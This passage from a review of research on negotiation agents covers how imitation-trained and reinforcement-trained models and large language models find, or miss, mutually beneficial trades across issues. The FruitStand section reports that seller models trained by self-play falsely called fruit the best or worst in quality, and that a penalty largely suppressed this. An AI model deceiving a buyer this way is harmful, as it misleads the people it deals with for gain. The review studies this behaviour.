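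Chawla and colleagues class arguments from other people's needs and appeals to fairness as competitive. Both went with lower totals, and the pattern largely held after controlling for the room for trade. One possible explanation is that a good story can win a package for the person who scores fewer points from it. The game assigned priorities at random, but the stories came from people's own lives, so someone for whom firewood was worth 3 points could have the more moving reason for needing it. One participant wrote afterwards, "My partner had better reasons for needing the firewood". The researchers also saw people who were satisfied with a low score because they found the other side's arguments justified.

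Negotiations that are already going badly could equally be causing the complaints about fairness, because people tend to complain after receiving a poor offer. The correlations are also weak, since −0.176 corresponds to about 3% of the variation in joint points. Everyone in the study had been coached to argue from their requirements, so people without that coaching might use these arguments differently.

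No label is specific to trades. Annotators marked the partner's offer in the sample dialogue, all the water for all the food, as "Non-strategic". The closest label is Coordination, which covers explicit offers of a trade but also general remarks about working together. Annotators used it 579 times, but agreement between them was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Chawla and colleagues left Coordination out of the correlations for this reason, so their analysis doesn't test whether proposing trades led to better deals.

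### Recognising a rare move

The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise seven of the strategies and evaluated them with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive guesses that are right. A classifier that found half the No-Need messages and was right in half its No-Need guesses would score 50 out of 100.

They first adapted BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, to each label separately. It scored 80.5 on questions about preferences but only 16.4 on No-Need, slightly below the 17.5 that a simple method based on word counts scored. Human annotators had little trouble with No-Need (their agreement was 0.77), so the likely problem was the shortage of examples. No-Need appears in only about 4% of messages, so a classifier can be right about 96% of the time by never predicting it.

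Chawla and colleagues then trained one model on all seven labels at once, so that what it learned from common strategies could help with rare ones. This raised the No-Need score to 36.4. Duplicating the messages that used a strategy, and first training the model on the dialogues without labels, raised it to 46.2. The average over all seven labels rose from 58.5 with separate models to 68.3.

An imitation model would also see few examples of people giving up an item. But recognising such a message is a different task from deciding when to send one. The CaSiNo paper trained no negotiating agent, so we can't tell from its classifier scores whether an agent would make these moves too rarely or at the wrong time.

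### Reading a partner's priorities

An agent needs some idea of what its partner wants to propose a good trade deliberately. In *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict the partner's priorities from an unfinished conversation. A pretrained language model converts each message into a list of numbers, and a second network combines these lists to give food, water and firewood each a score between 0 and 1. Sorting the scores gives the predicted order of priority.

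During training, the model learns from pairs of items. If the partner values item h more than item l, and the model gives them scores s_h and s_l, the loss for that pair is

max(0, 0.3 − (s_h − s_l))

Scores of 0.7 and 0.5 are in the right order, but the gap of 0.2 is 0.1 short of the 0.3 required for zero loss, so the loss is 0.1. The researchers supplied the partner's true order for every training dialogue, information that an imitation model doesn't receive.

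They also used two further sources of training data. One consisted of short artificial dialogues made from the reasons that participants had written before negotiating. The other was Deal or No Deal, with its items renamed as camping supplies. After five messages from the partner, the models predicted the full order correctly as follows:

| Training data | Full order correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.5% |
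| Deal or No Deal, items renamed | 45.2% |
| CaSiNo | 60.1% |
| CaSiNo, artificial dialogues and Deal or No Deal | 63.6% |

The best model identified the partner's top priority 82.8% of the time. On a sample of 100 dialogues, it got the full order right in 66%, compared with 75% for a human expert, who was one of the researchers. Some errors were probably unavoidable, because people spent their early messages on small talk or discussed only their favourite item.

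The model in the second row of the table was trained only on the bare offers of Deal or No Deal, yet it inferred priorities in campsite conversations far better than chance. When the researchers tested such a model on Deal or No Deal, it found the full order of the partner's priorities in 60.7% of cases after two messages from the partner. They had kept only dialogues with at least four messages and three different values, which may have made the task easier. Even so, people's priorities could often be inferred from their offers, which makes the plain language of that corpus an even weaker explanation for the 2017 network's missed trades.

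The best model was right in 68.8% of cases with little room for trade. It did worst, at 60.3%, in cases with a lot of room for trade, where its predictions would have been most useful. Chawla and colleagues suggest that people state more preferences and make more offers when they compete for the same items. Another possibility is that the model sometimes mixed up the two speakers, which would produce the wrong order only when their preferences differed.

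Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, improved the predictions by training a model with 8 billion parameters on CaSiNo. It is about 64 times the size of the 2022 model. On a measure that gives more weight to early predictions, it predicted the full order correctly in 53.8% of cases, compared with 48.7% for the 2022 model.

### Knowing the order and using it

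A correct estimate helps only if it affects what the agent does. Cui and Lin tested this with another model of the same size, which outputs a probability for each of the six possible orders before choosing an action. It was trained on examples from a larger procedure, in which a language model rated how well the conversation fitted each order, Bayes' rule turned the ratings into probabilities, and a planner ranked every possible division by the agent's own points plus the partner's expected points.

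The researchers showed the trained model parts of 150 human dialogues and asked for its next move. In 116 of the 181 cases that involved a decision or an offer, the model gave the highest probability to the correct order. In 67 of those 116 cases, it chose a different action from the one the planner would have recommended from the model's own probabilities. Its action matched the planner's about 42% of the time, whether its estimate was right or wrong.

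They then replaced the model's probabilities with complete certainty in the correct order. This changed the model's action in only 1.5% of cases, while certainty in a wrong order changed it in 1.8%. A version trained without the probabilities matched human decisions slightly better. So the model seems to have learned to estimate what the partner wanted, but to choose its actions largely without using that estimate.

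Departing from this planner isn't necessarily poor bargaining, because the planner counts the partner's points as much as the agent's own. If the runner in the sample dialogue had followed it, he or she would have offered the partner all the food and firewood and settled for 15 points. The replacement test avoids this problem because it shows that the model's actions barely depended on its estimate, whether or not the planner's choices were good. But the model never completed a negotiation in these tests, so it has no joint points to compare with people's. It also learned from the procedure's output, so a model that imitates people directly may not show the same weak connection between estimate and action.

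### An agent trained on the campsite dialogues

In *ASTRA*, Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025) measured the joint score of an agent they trained on CaSiNo as a baseline for a different system. They first trained Flan-T5, a pretrained language model, to imitate the dialogues. They then trained it through self-play with its own score as the reward, following the method of *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), a study of agents with different rewards.

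In 100 simulated negotiations, the agent scored 18.86 points on average, and its partner, the large language model GPT-4o with ordinary instructions, scored 19.06. Neither side ever walked away, so the joint total of 37.92 doesn't depend on how failures are counted. If the simulations used all combinations of priorities equally often, the pair captured 1.92 of the 4 points available above 36, or slightly less than half. The 2017 imitation network and its copy also scored about halfway between random divisions and perfect play.

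The similarity is only suggestive, because the 2025 agent had gone through reinforcement learning and had a very different partner, GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have missed some of the trades itself, because the researchers saw it propose more packages than existed and accept offers that contradicted its stated preferences. They don't report how the agent scored before self-play, so we can't separate what it learned by imitation from what it learned from the reward.

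The paper nevertheless attributes the weaknesses of earlier agents partly to "bounded rationality" in human data, meaning the limits that people's knowledge, attention and emotions place on their decisions. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* likewise says that an imitation model can't by itself take the strategic actions that negotiation requires. Neither claim shows that the weaknesses come from the people in CaSiNo. Testing that would require comparing people with an imitation model, as in 2017.

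JobInterview, another corpus from 2021, could provide a similar test in a different setting. In its 2,639 dialogues, an employer and an employee negotiate issues such as salary and workload. The conversations average 12.7 turns, about as many as in CaSiNo, and the survey of negotiation systems classes both corpora as integrative. JobInterview has more than twice as many dialogues as CaSiNo, which would give an imitation model more examples to learn from, but there is also little direct evidence on the joint points of agents trained on it.

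## 2021 to 2023: Changing the training data, the reward and the practice partner

By 2018 it was clear that many people walk away from an agent rewarded only for its own score, even when its sentences were written by people. Researchers then tried changing the transcripts, the practice partner and the reward. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues added new dialogues during training, mainly to give the agent a better practice partner. In 2023, *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, by some of the researchers who had built CaSiNo, kept the Deal or No Deal transcripts but changed the partner and the reward. People reached agreement more often with some of the new agents, but there is less evidence that the agents had learned to trade.

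### New examples for the practice partner

The slides for a talk by Kwon and colleagues describe an imitation model as having a "bias inherited from dataset". An agent trained by reinforcement learning inherits the same bias indirectly, because it practices against a frozen imitation model. Alternating reward updates with imitation updates, as in 2017, reintroduces it directly. The researchers were most concerned that the transcripts had too little disagreement and variety, which makes a model too ready to compromise. This bias is different from the fixed-pie bias.

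Their remedy was to keep improving the partner while the agent trained. Both sides exchanged dialogue acts, not sentences, and the training repeated four steps:

1. The agent negotiates with the partner and learns from its own score, using the 2017 method.
2. The program calculates how unusual each negotiation was for the partner. The score for negotiation n is s_n = min log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, c), where xₜ runs over the agent's acts, p is the probability under the partner's model, and c stands for the items and the agent's values.
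3. The program picks the 500 negotiations with the lowest scores. An expert takes over the partner's side and finishes the conversation with the agent.
4. The partner learns to imitate the expert's replies along with the original data, and the agent goes back to practising against it.

The score is a minimum, so one surprising act is enough to flag a negotiation as novel. If the partner's model gives the agent's acts probabilities of 30%, 20% and 1%, the score is −4.6, the natural logarithm of 0.01. A negotiation in which every act has a probability of 10% scores −2.3, so it counts as less novel.

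The agent might demand everything, turn after turn, and the partner might give in. If the expert refuses these demands, the partner learns to refuse them too, and the tactic stops working. The agent never imitates the expert. The annotations affect it only by changing which of its moves succeed, so it can learn moves that don't appear in any transcript.

In the experiments, an imitation model trained on the full Deal or No Deal corpus stood in for the human expert. The agent and its partner started from a subset of that corpus, limited to dialogues in which fewer than half of the acts were distinct. The experiment therefore tested whether the method could recover what the subset left out, not whether it could take an agent beyond the original corpus. The researchers left human annotators to future work and estimated that 50 people could supply 500 annotations in about 10 minutes.

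### Between imitation and reinforcement learning

Kwon and colleagues measured each agent's lead over its partner, its agreement rate and the share of its agreed deals that were Pareto-optimal (its Pareto rate). Against the simulated expert, the agent trained only by reinforcement learning had the largest lead but the lowest Pareto and agreement rates. The imitation model and the agent that alternated reward and imitation updates had small leads but high Pareto and agreement rates. The new method's lead and Pareto rate both fell between those of the imitation model and the agent trained only by reinforcement learning. Pareto rates in these tests ranged from roughly 30% to 60%.

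The researchers also counted negotiations that reached the "maximal joint score". The imitation model did so in 7%, the alternating agent in 6%, the agent with the new method in 4% and the reinforcement-trained agent in 3%. These figures are oddly low if the term means the highest joint total available. In the earlier example with three books, three hats and a ball, 2 of the 32 possible divisions reach that total, so a random choice would succeed about 6% of the time. The researchers may have meant something stricter, so the ranking of the agents is more informative than the percentages.

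An example from the slides shows why one agent can have a higher Pareto rate while another has a higher joint total. The two sides divide a book, three hats and a ball. The agent values the book at 3, each hat at 1 and the ball at 4. Its partner values the book at 3, each hat at 2 and the ball at 1.

| Agent's training | What happened | Agent's and partner's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
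| Alternating reward and imitation | The agent proposed to keep the book and the ball, and the partner agreed | 7 and 6 | 13 |
| New dialogues for the partner | The agent insisted on the book, the ball and two hats | 9 and 2 | 11 |
| Reward only | The agent kept demanding everything, and they never agreed | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The two negotiators could earn at most 13 points together. Both deals are Pareto-optimal, but the agent trained with the new dialogues took two hats that were worth more to its partner. It earned 2 points more than the alternating agent, while its partner earned 4 fewer than the alternating agent's partner.

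The results were similar when the agents negotiated with people. Each of 101 participants negotiated with all five models, including the expert. The new agent did better for itself than the alternating agent and reached Pareto-optimal deals more often than the reinforcement-trained one. Every model did worse than its human partners. Participants rated the new agent and the alternating agent among the fairest and most effective, and wanted those two to represent them, even though the reinforcement-trained agent scored more points against the participants.

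The experiment does provide some evidence that the transcripts matter. The expert was trained on the full corpus and the basic imitation model on the subset, using the same method, and the expert's deals were Pareto-optimal more often. The subset was also smaller, so the difference in variety may not fully explain the result. As the partner improved, fewer of the agent's acts were unexpected, so the expert supplied less of each new dialogue. The partner's own Pareto rate then declined.

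When the agent also trained directly on the expert's dialogues, its lead shrank and its Pareto rate rose. The researchers also tried rewarding Pareto-optimal deals directly, by adding a bonus of 1 to the agent's own score for each one. Agreement improved, but the Pareto rate fell, both with the ordinary score out of 10 and with a version scaled to a maximum of 1. They suspect that a yes-or-no bonus gives too little guidance, because a near miss gets no bonus, just like a terrible deal. Even if the bonus had raised the Pareto rate, the agent might not have learned to trade across issues, because very lopsided deals can also be Pareto-optimal.

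### Why the practice partner accepts bad offers

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* attributes the problem to the practice partner. It argues that because about 80% of the Deal or No Deal transcripts end in agreement, a model trained on them learns to accept deals almost regardless of their value. An agent that practises against this model then learns to make the kind of demands that led people to walk away in 2017 and 2018.

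Two copies of the trained agent usually fail to reach a deal, because neither has learned to concede. Across 388 conversations, such pairs averaged 2.17 joint points with failures counted as zero. The deals they did reach averaged 12.7 joint points, which implies that only about 17% of the conversations ended in agreement.

One conversation between the standard agent and its partner, an imitation model, shows how little the partner may demand. They divide two books, a hat and three balls. For the agent, each book is worth 1 point, and the hat and each ball are worth 2. For the partner, the hat is worth 7, each ball 1 and the books nothing. The partner offers the agent all the balls and one book, which would give each side 7 points. The agent replies "i will take the balls and hat", and the partner says "deal". The agent scores 8. The partner gets the two books and scores 0, the same as if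 it had walked away.

If the agent had given up the hat for both books, it would still have scored 8 points and the partner would have scored 7, for a joint total of 15, the highest possible. But the agent's reward was its own score, which was 8 either way, so it could not learn from this conversation to prefer the trade. If the partner had refused to give up the hat, the agent would have earned nothing by insisting on it and 8 points by making the trade.

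The number of agreements in the transcripts can't fully explain a partner like this one. People in the corpus averaged about 6 points, so most of those who agreed must have accepted something of value. A model that imitated them accurately would have learned that people say "deal" to good offers much more often than to worthless ones. This partner evidently hadn't learned to base its answer on how many points an offer was worth to it, which is a weakness of the model as well as a possible effect of the data.

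### A reward for smaller gaps

One of the two changes in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* was to the reward. The researchers took a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to describe people who care about more than their own payoff:

Uᵢ(x) = xᵢ − a · max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ) − b · max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the agent's score and xⱼ is the partner's. The coefficient a sets the penalty for falling behind and b the penalty for being ahead, with b ≤ a and 0 ≤ b < 1. If both are zero, the reward is the agent's own score. For the "fair" agents, both are 0.75, so the reward is the agent's score minus three-quarters of the gap between the two scores.

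| Agent's and partner's points | Joint points | Selfish reward | Fair reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 and 7 | 15 | 8 | 7.25 |
| 6 and 5 | 11 | 6 | 5.25 |
| 7 and 6 | 13 | 7 | 6.25 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 and 10 | 17 | 7 | 4.75 |

The first two rows are the actual deal and the missed trade from the last example, and the fair reward clearly favours the trade. It also ranks a deal of 7 and 6 above one of 6 and 5, whereas the Stanford team's 2018 fairness reward scored them equally. But the fair reward doesn't always favour the deal with more joint points. A deal of 5 and 5 earns the agent more than one of 7 and 10, so the reward can steer an agent away from a trade that greatly helps its partner. A deal of 1 and 9 earns −5, which is worse than the zero for walking away.

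### Six agents and 583 human conversations

The other change was to the practice partner. The researchers combined two rewards with three partners, a 2 × 3 design, and trained the six agents in stages:

1. They trained an imitation model by the 2017 method.
2. They trained one selfish and one fair agent against the imitation model. The selfish one is the standard agent from earlier work.
3. They froze these two agents and used each as the practice partner for another selfish agent and another fair one.

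Every agent started as a copy of the imitation model and practised for nearly 16,000 conversations. If a conversation reached 20 messages, both sides scored zero. A selfish agent that made no concessions to a selfish partner therefore often scored zero.

The researchers then recruited people on Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person negotiated once, and each agent had between 90 and 103 conversations. The participants earned $12 an hour and could win one of 15 $10 prizes. Higher scores and more effort improved their odds.

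| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Walkaways | Agent's and person's points, failures as zero | Joint points, failures as zero | Joint points per agreed deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 19.8% | 5.58 and 4.70 | 10.28 | 12.82 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 5.20 and 4.59 | 9.79 | 12.96 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 and 6.18 | 12.09 | 13.39 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.2% | 5.99 and 5.72 | 11.71 | 12.35 |
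| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 6.04 and 5.87 | 11.91 | 12.67 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 5.80 and 5.59 | 11.39 | 12.01 |

The three selfish agents provide the best test of the diagnosis because they shared the same transcripts, starting network and reward, and differed only in their practice partners. People walked away from about a fifth to a quarter of conversations with the two agents that had practised against an imitation model or a fair agent, and from about a tenth with the agent that had practised against another selfish one. A fault in the transcripts might explain why the imitation model gives in so easily, but changing the practice partner removed about half of the standard agent's walkaways without changing the transcripts.

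The difference in walkaways among the selfish agents was statistically significant (p = 0.02). But the tests treated each conversation as an independent observation, and only one agent was trained for each combination. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different agents from different random starts, and this design can't separate that variation from the effect of the partner.

No agent trained only by imitation took part in the human tests, so the study doesn't measure how much any of the six agents improved on imitation. The 2017 results can't be used for that comparison because the two studies scored mismatched deals differently. In almost 30% of the 2023 conversations, the agent and the person entered different final deals, mostly because one of them had made a mistake. The researchers read these conversations, worked out what the two had agreed and scored that deal. In 2017,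 conflicting entries scored zero, a rule that would have lowered the scores of all six agents.

### Fewer walkaways or more trades

When negotiating with people, the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner averaged 12.09 joint points, 1.81 more than the standard agent's 10.28. If the standard agent had reached agreement as often and its deals had stayed the same quality, its average would have risen by about 1.3 points. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from more people staying to make a deal. Better deals account for the other 0.5 points. Among agreed deals, the selfish agent averaged 0.57 points more, with a standard error of about 0.5, so that difference could be due to chance.

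Most of the gain, 1.48 of the extra 1.81 points, went to the human partners. The six agents' own scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* concludes that the selfish agent with a selfish partner outperformed the others, and compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people who pursue their own interests end up helping others. That agent did clearly better than the standard agent, but its average joint score was only 0.18 points higher than the best fair agent's, well within the margin of error.

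Fair agents earned more joint points overall than selfish ones, averaging 11.67 against 10.72, because few people refused to deal with them. When they reached a deal, it was worth slightly less on average than the selfish agents' deals. As in 2017, some of that difference could arise because stubborn agents fail to reach a deal in more of the difficult negotiations, which are then left out of the average. The fair agents also settled faster, averaging fewer than five messages against six to nine for the selfish agents.

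In the sample conversation for each of the three fair agents, one side ends up with two items that are worthless to it but worth 4 points in total to the other side. In one, the agent and a person divide three books, a hat and two balls. The agent values each book and the hat at 2 and each ball at 1. The person values the hat at 8, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. The person asks for the hat and two books and offers the agent the rest. The agent replies "deal" at once, so it scores 4 and the person scores 8. If the agent had also asked for the person's two books, both would have scored 8, which is a more equal result with a higher total.

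In the paper's example of a creative solution, the selfish agent with a selfish partner came closer to trading. The items are a book, three hats and a ball. The agent values the book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 5, while the person values only the book, at 10. The agent first asks for the ball and the book, which would give it 7 points and the person nothing. It then proposes to take the ball and two hats, which would still give it 7 but would give the person 10.

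Even this deal wastes a point, because the person receives a hat that is worth nothing to them and 1 point to the agent. If the agent had kept the hat, it would have scored 8 and the person would still have scored 10. The final offer doesn't show that the agent had worked out which items the person wanted. It may have been looking for another split that gave it 7 points and that the person would accept, and helped the person by doing so.

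In another conversation, the same agent turned down a deal with the best joint total and got more for itself in one with a lower total. It valued each of four hats at 2, each of two balls at 1 and the book at nothing. The person valued the book at 4, each ball at 3 and the hats at nothing, and offered all the hats. Accepting would have given the agent 8 points and the person 10. The agent demanded the book as well, then a ball, and the person gave up a ball. The agent finished with 9 points and the person with 7.

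Conversations between agents give slightly better evidence of improved deals. When the six agents negotiated with the fair agent that had practised against the imitation model, nearly every conversation ended in agreement, so walkaways could hardly have distorted the averages. Deals between this fair agent and the selfish agent that had practised against a selfish partner averaged 14.0 joint points. The fair agent's deals with the standard agent averaged 13.6, and its deals with a copy of itself averaged 13.4. The gain of 0.4 over the standard agent is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for these tests.

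People were also happier with agents that gave them more. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their satisfaction with the outcome at 4.2 to 4.3 after negotiating with the fair agents, 4.0 after the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner, and 3.6 after the standard agent. The researchers suggest that an agent should ideally practise against many kinds of partner and learn when to give way. They tried this, but the training became unstable when the partner wasn't fixed, as in 2017.

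### Bundles and a fruit stall

*INA* replaced human transcripts with 4,163 machine-written dialogues about electronic products sold with accessories. A program set the order of moves and the prices by rule, the language model GPT-J wrote the messages, and three people corrected them. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2, another pretrained language model, to imitate these dialogues, then trained it further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the model. The reward combined several measures, including whether the message carried out the intended move and the size of the price gap.

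In *INA*, "integrative" means that buyer and seller can add or remove products as well as change the price. In the sample conversation, a seller offers a tablet, a stylus and a memory card for 92,800, then drops the price to 91,100 without the stylus, which the customer doesn't need. Both gain if the stylus is worth less than 1,700 to the customer and more than that to the seller. The rules track each side's current price and the seller's minimum, but not what an accessory is worth to the customer, so it is impossible to tell whether leaving out the stylus is a cross-issue trade or only a smaller sale. *INA*'s claim of better negotiation is therefore little evidence of joint gains.

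The larger models of this period also made it possible to repeat the 2017 comparison between people and an imitation model. In *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained T5 by imitation and then by self-play. T5 is a pretrained model built on the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. They replaced Deal or No Deal with a new game in which a buyer chooses one of three kinds of fruit from a seller. The buyer knows only their own preferences, while the seller knows only the quality and profit. Their corpus, FruitStand, contains 4,232 human dialogues from this game.

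The buyer's score is preference × quality, and the seller's is the buyer's score plus the profit. In one scenario, the buyer has a preference of 2 for both apples and oranges. The apples have a quality of 4 and a profit of 16, and the oranges a quality of 10 and a profit of 11. Apples would give the buyer 8 and the seller 24, while oranges would give them 20 and 31. Both do better with oranges, but the buyer can learn this only from the seller. The buyer takes only one kind of fruit, so neither side can give up one item for another. The game therefore tests whether they share useful information, not whether they make cross-issue trades.

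When one fruit was best for both sides, people chose it in 75.8% of the test dialogues. Two imitation models chose it in 64.2%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 78.8% when it alternated with imitation, and to 75.2% without the imitation updates. With imitation alone, T5 fell about 12 percentage points short of the people it imitated, although it had learned English from a huge amount of other text. This agrees with the 2017 result that imitation can lose some of the skill in the transcripts. The improvement with reinforcement learning came only from models playing each other, and the seller's score already included the buyer's, so it doesn't show that self-play would help as much in a game with more conflict.

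The researchers also checked whether sellers falsely called a fruit the best or worst in quality. People did so in 18 of the 423 test dialogues and the imitation models in 32. During reinforcement learning, the count varied between 6 and 41. A penalty of 2 points cut it to zero or one, but at some stages of training the seller stopped saying "the best" even when it was true.

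## 2023 to 2026: Whether large language models trade across issues without negotiation training

The imitation models of 2017 to 2023 learned to bargain from one set of transcripts, so researchers could compare a model's deals with those of the people it copied. They can't do this with GPT-4 and other general-purpose language models, which learned from vast amounts of varied text and were then trained to follow instructions and give helpful answers. To make one negotiate, a researcher only has to write a prompt with the rules, the items and the model's private values.

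If a large language model without negotiation training misses a trade across issues, the cause could be human haggling in its training text, later training to be helpful, poor arithmetic or the prompt. Finding a trade is also hard to interpret, because the training text probably included explanations of logrolling and may have included the test itself. Researchers can still measure how many points the models leave unclaimed and whether people leave fewer on the same task.

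Early tests mostly looked for things other than trades across issues. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 bargain with each other and found irrational behaviour in all of them, including anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. A model can avoid anchoring on a price and still overlook a trade between two issues.

### Three skills behind a deliberate trade

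To propose a good trade on purpose, an agent has to know its own values, infer its partner's and make an offer that uses both. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested these skills separately. They built 35 tasks from Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo, JobInterview and a smaller collection of dialogues about dividing artefacts. They gave the tasks to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and four smaller open models (Mistral-7B, Wizard-13B and two sizes of Vicuna). None of these models had extra training for negotiation. For comparison, they trained a separate copy of Flan-T5, a much smaller model, for each task.

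Before any dialogue began, the models answered questions about their own side, such as which item they valued most and how many points they could earn. GPT-4 got 81% right on average, although a simple program could have answered every question from the prompt. When asked to reason step by step, it scored close to 100% on the arithmetic tasks that the researchers tried. But models got worse at recalling their own priorities as the conversation grew longer, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to a bias towards recent text. A model could therefore lose track of its priorities before it has to judge an offer.

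Longer conversations made it easier to infer the partner's priorities. GPT-4 inferred them best, while most of the smaller models did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. On two sets of questions about highest and lowest priorities, one easier than the other, GPT-4 was right 91% and 82.5% of the time, compared with 42% and 46% for Mistral-7B.

For the third skill, the models wrote the next message in a human dialogue. Five experts, including some of the researchers, rated a sample of 50 examples from 1 to 5 on how well each message served the writer's goal.

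| Writer of the message | Strategy rating, Deal or No Deal | Strategy rating, CaSiNo |
|---|---|---|
| The person in the transcript | 4.39 | 3.38 |
| Flan-T5, trained on the corpus | 4.18 | 2.79 |
| GPT-4 | 4.04 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-33B | 3.74 | 3.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.50 | 3.01 |

GPT-4 scored significantly below people on Deal or No Deal but not on CaSiNo, while the small model trained on the transcripts scored significantly below people only on CaSiNo. Imitating a corpus seems to have helped more with bare offers than with conversations about camping needs, where general knowledge of language may matter more. On both corpora, GPT-4's messages fitted the conversation about as well as people's did, so its remaining weakness was in what it proposed.

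In one CaSiNo dialogue, the partner mentions being good at making fires and offers to give up all the wood. The models didn't use this rare and helpful hint in their counter-offers. They also tended to agree to unfair offers, and Kwon and colleagues found it hard to change this by rewording the prompt. They blame next-word prediction training, which favours plausible replies over strategic ones. The explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it by varying the training.

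These ratings can't show whether a model trades across issues, because no conversation continued to a deal. An expert might also rate a firm demand highly even if it blocks a trade. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### People and language models trading chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes for people and language models under the same conditions. Three players each start with 10 chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value per chip of between 10 cents and $1. The players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, with nine offers in all, and cannot communicate in any other way.

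Suppose two players each value green chips at 50 cents, but one values blue chips at 20 cents and the other at 90. If the first gives the second a blue chip for a green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40. Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off than at the start, and scored each group by the share of that gain it achieved. A group that never traded scored zero. Players can gain only by exchanging goods they value differently, so the score reflects trades across issues.

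The researchers paid 216 people according to their gains, then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro (both May 2024 versions). In the game with three colours, GPT-4o captured 62% of the possible gain and people captured 59%, a negligible difference. Across games with two, three and four colours, people and GPT-4o captured between 54% and 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured between 42% and 45%. Prompting each model to draft several offers and then choose one did not substantially improve its results.

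A third type of player was a Bayesian agent, a program written for this game. It starts with every combination of values the other players might have and rules out those inconsistent with how they respond to offers. On its turn, it makes the offer with the highest expected gain for itself, taking into account the chance of refusal. Groups of these agents captured 74% to 80% of the possible gain, even though other players often refused their offers. Each agent pursued only its own gain, so selfishness alone doesn't explain why people and language models missed trades. However, the program had an advantage because its partners were copies that accepted any profitable offer, while people might have refused more often.

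GPT-4o and people reached similar totals but made different kinds of offers. People usually asked for about as many chips as they gave, and most of their offers would have benefited them. The language models often offered several chips for one, sometimes as many as five. More of their offers than people's would have left them worse off, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. A trade that leaves the proposer worse off can still raise the group's total if the chips go to someone who values them more, but it doesn't benefit both sides. The 62% may therefore overstate how often GPT-4o found mutually beneficial trades.

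Early concessions also used up chips that the models could have exchanged on better terms later. In the paper's illustration, one player swaps nine red chips for nine blue ones and gains $1.80. On the next turn, another player offers ten blue for ten red, which would have been worth $2, but the first player has only one red chip left.

Qian and colleagues suggest that the models may concede because they were trained on cooperative conversations, because they avoid risk or because they have learned to avoid unequal outcomes, but say the causes remain unclear. None of these explanations is the fixed-pie bias. Two newer models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades. The close match with people therefore applies to only one model, from 2024, in a game without conversation.

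### A job contract with trades built in

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) mainly tests how models handle deadlines, but its experiment also gave them an unusually clear opportunity to trade across issues. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, negotiating seven issues adapted from a teaching exercise called New Recruit. The table gives the most points each side could earn on each issue.

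| Issue | Manager | Candidate | Relation between their interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 4,800 | 4,800 | Opposed, equally important |
| Location | 2,800 | 2,800 | Opposed, equally important |
| Starting date | 4,000 | 1,200 | Opposed, matters more to the manager |
| Vacation | 1,200 | 4,000 | Opposed, matters more to the candidate |
| First salary review | 1,500 | 2,500 | Opposed, matters more to the candidate |
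| Start of insurance | 225 | 900 | Opposed, matters more to the candidate |
| Training budget | 1,800 | 3,000 | Both want the largest |

The most valuable trade is between the starting date and vacation. If the two sides choose the middle option on both issues, the candidate starts on 1 September with five days of vacation, and each side earns 2,600 points from the two issues. If the candidate instead starts on 1 August and gets ten days of vacation, each side earns 4,000.

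Under the payoff tables, a pair can earn at most 23,800 joint points. A pair would earn 20,375 by agreeing on the largest training budget, starting insurance after one month (that issue has no middle option) and choosing the middle option on the other issues. Trading across issues could therefore add about 3,400 points. The next table shows the average joint value of the first and last offers when the models knew only the total time available. The averages include offers that nobody accepted, so failed negotiations don't count as zero.

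| Model | First offer | Last offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19,839 | 21,515 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19,095 | 21,032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20,302 | 19,806 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 20,088 | 19,476 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19,936 | 18,758 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 17,911 | 18,540 |

Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini finished above the middle-option contract. GPT-5's last offers captured about a third of the gain available from trading, and GPT-5-mini's captured about a fifth. Offers from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1-chat-latest and GPT-4.1 became less valuable to the pair as the talks went on, as if these models had exchanged concessions without regard to which issues mattered most to each side.

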